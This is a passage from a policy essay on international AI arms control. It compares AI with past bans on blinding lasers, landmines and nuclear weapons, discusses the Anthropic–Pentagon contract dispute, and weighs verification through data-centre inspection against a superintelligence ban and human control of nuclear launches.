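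The political coalition is also incomplete. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that the American left has largely mocked or ignored the technology, although it could affect the work and incomes of the people the left wants to protect. If unions and churches made AI a priority, they could bring an organised membership that the existing campaigns lack. Meanwhile, Chesterman points out that much of the economy now depends on the success of AI companies, so a politician who slowed them down might be blamed for falling share prices and lost jobs.

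Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out or run an independent national campaign against one of its main economic goals. Influence is more likely to come through a few trusted scientists, as it did in Moscow, and China has scientists with the necessary standing. But Soviet leaders wanted relief from an arms race they could hardly afford, whereas China's leaders expect AI to make the country richer.

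### Companies that make the decisions

Governments owned every weapon in the earlier cases. With frontier AI, Chesterman writes, private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. International agreements seldom apply to these firms directly. In a 2024 UN agreement, states committed to keeping their technology laws in line with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

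Companies might be easier to influence than armies, because a few executives can change a company's policy without a treaty, and they depend on skilled staff, who can resign. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is the clearest test of this so far.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The dispute became public in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to halt their contracts with the company, DW reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different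 laws and ordered military contractors not to do business with it.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal.

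Anthropic kept its two limits even though, by its own account, the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Few governments have paid that much to keep a rule on weapons. But Anthropic's refusal covered only its own product, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from other companies. The case also shows that a government can punish a company for exercising more restraint than the law requires, a danger that armies do not face. Competitors might conclude that such limits are too expensive.

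Anthropic's position was also less absolute than a moral prohibition. The company called domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but it objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI is not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. That objection could disappear as the technology improves.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally the same month the dispute became public. It was willing to lose customers over two uses of its models, but not to fall behind competitors in developing them. One company's decisions are weak evidence, but armies made much the same choice over lasers. Companies may therefore be easier than armies to persuade to give up particular uses, but no easier to persuade to give up the capabilities that keep them in business.

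States can still overrule companies, though their policies may not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on some advanced models as well as on chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule on models but kept controls on chips.

### Nine years for lasers

The ban on blinding lasers took nine years, from a proposal at the Red Cross conference in 1986 to the protocol of 1995. An AI ban that took as long and was adopted in 2026 would have been proposed in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and adopted it in 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to hurriedly add rules for a kind of system they had not anticipated in the original draft. The 2023 pause letter applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, which many models have since surpassed.

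Diplomacy is sometimes faster. Governments went from the Ottawa meeting to a signed landmine treaty in 14 months, but surgeons and campaigners had already spent years preparing the evidence. Mines also hardly changed during the talks, whereas a study of one generation of AI models may be out of date before delegates read it.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that rules made in advance last longer when they describe a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. The laser protocol forbids weapons designed to blind, whatever the wavelength. But the Hague conference of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters. A rule that only people may order a nuclear strike would survive many changes in software, but a limit based on computing power would not.

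Speed also matters less for some rules than for others. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations adopt AI more slowly than laboratories improve it, governments have more time to regulate its use in hospitals or armies than to regulate what the next model can do. Loss of control is the exception, because a dangerous system might cause harm inside a laboratory before anyone adopted it.

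Chesterman is pessimistic about acting early, arguing that major changes in world institutions usually follow a crisis. The treaty that protected the ozone layer is a partial exception. Interest can also fade quickly. Governments founded AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, but by 2025 the series had become an "AI Action" summit that many attendees compared to a trade fair. Scharre and Lamberth give some reason for patience. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, though many of the resulting agreements failed in war.

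### What an inspector could see

Nuclear inspectors can count missiles and measure radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

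The data centres that train large models are easier to find, because they need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors inside a data centre could check much of what remote monitoring cannot. They could therefore enforce a limit on computing better than a limit on capability, even though capability is what people worry about.

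Scharre and Lamberth warn that inspection can expose a military system's weaknesses to a rival and that, as with autonomous weapons, a later software update could invalidate the results. They suggest continuous monitoring, or limits on something visible. For example, a treaty could ban all small armed drones, not just those with advanced software. General-purpose models offer no such visible substitute, because the same machines can train a dangerous system or a harmless one.

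There is little experience of verifying arms treaties outside the nuclear field. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two other major arms treaties that have them. Members have since abandoned one of these, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The other, on chemical weapons, allows inspections at short notice when one member suspects another of a violation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used this right.

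The more a state could gain by cheating on a treaty, the more verification the treaty needs. The landmine ban has no permanent inspectorate, yet most members have kept to it, and a state would gain little by hiding a few thousand mines. Secretly building superintelligence, however, might give a state a permanent advantage over its rivals, so the most ambitious proposals for AI need the most inspection. Scientists could help as American and Soviet seismologists did in 1986, by trying out verification methods together before their governments agree on a treaty.

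### A ban on superintelligence and a rule on nuclear launches

The conditions give very different results for two current proposals. One is the general ban on superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's statement. The other is the narrow principle of human control over nuclear use, which Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

| Condition | Ban on superintelligence | Human control of nuclear use |
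|---|---|---|
| Provable harm | Partly: experts dispute the forecast | Yes: nobody disputes what a mistaken launch would do |
| Clear object | No: nobody can yet say which system would qualify | Partly: clear for the order to launch, less so for software that advises |
| Low utility | No: whoever controlled it would expect a huge advantage | Yes: leaders want to keep the decision themselves |
| Trusted speakers | Partly: experts are divided and some have a stake | Yes: supporters need not agree about superintelligence |
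| Leading government | No: even Britain's proposal stops well short of a ban | Yes: the United States and China |
| No veto | No: either country could stop it | Yes: both chose to agree |
| Home pressure | Partly: some in the United States, hardly any in China | No: few voters have heard of it |

The ban on superintelligence does not fully meet any of the conditions. Its rating on utility could change if leaders in both countries became convinced that nobody could control such a system. Soviet leaders changed their minds about missile defence in a similar way before the 1972 treaty.

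Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed another way to reach restraint, which Hatz describes. If each power could sabotage the other's data centres, both might be too afraid to try for dominance. Churches and campaigners would have little part in restraint that rests on fear. A mistaken attack on a data centre could also start a war.

The rule on nuclear launches fully meets five conditions and lacks only pressure at home. Every earlier success had at least a little such pressure, but it seemed the easiest condition to replace. Chesterman, discussing Maas's book, notes that a limit on AI in nuclear command seems to be gaining support. Scientists and campaigners have asked for such a limit, but there is no public evidence that they persuaded Biden or Xi, and both men had an obvious interest in keeping humans in control of the decision to launch.

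Compliance would also be difficult to verify. Scharre and Lamberth think other countries probably could not observe how a state uses AI in its nuclear command. Self-interest may be enough to make leaders comply in normal times. But a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that could retaliate without them, and its rivals might never know it had built one.

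The two presidents also left open how much a human decision is worth when software has prepared it. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles, recommends a response and leaves a president six minutes to approve it. A person would still give the order, as the rule requires, but would have little chance to find out if the warning was false. Maas argued in 2019 that many military uses of AI would remain prone to the accidents that complex systems produce even when everyone follows the rules, and that promises of "meaningful human control" were therefore largely inadequate. To guard against such an accident, governments would have to agree on what the software may present to a leader and how people can check it. They would then have to discuss warning systems that they keep secret.
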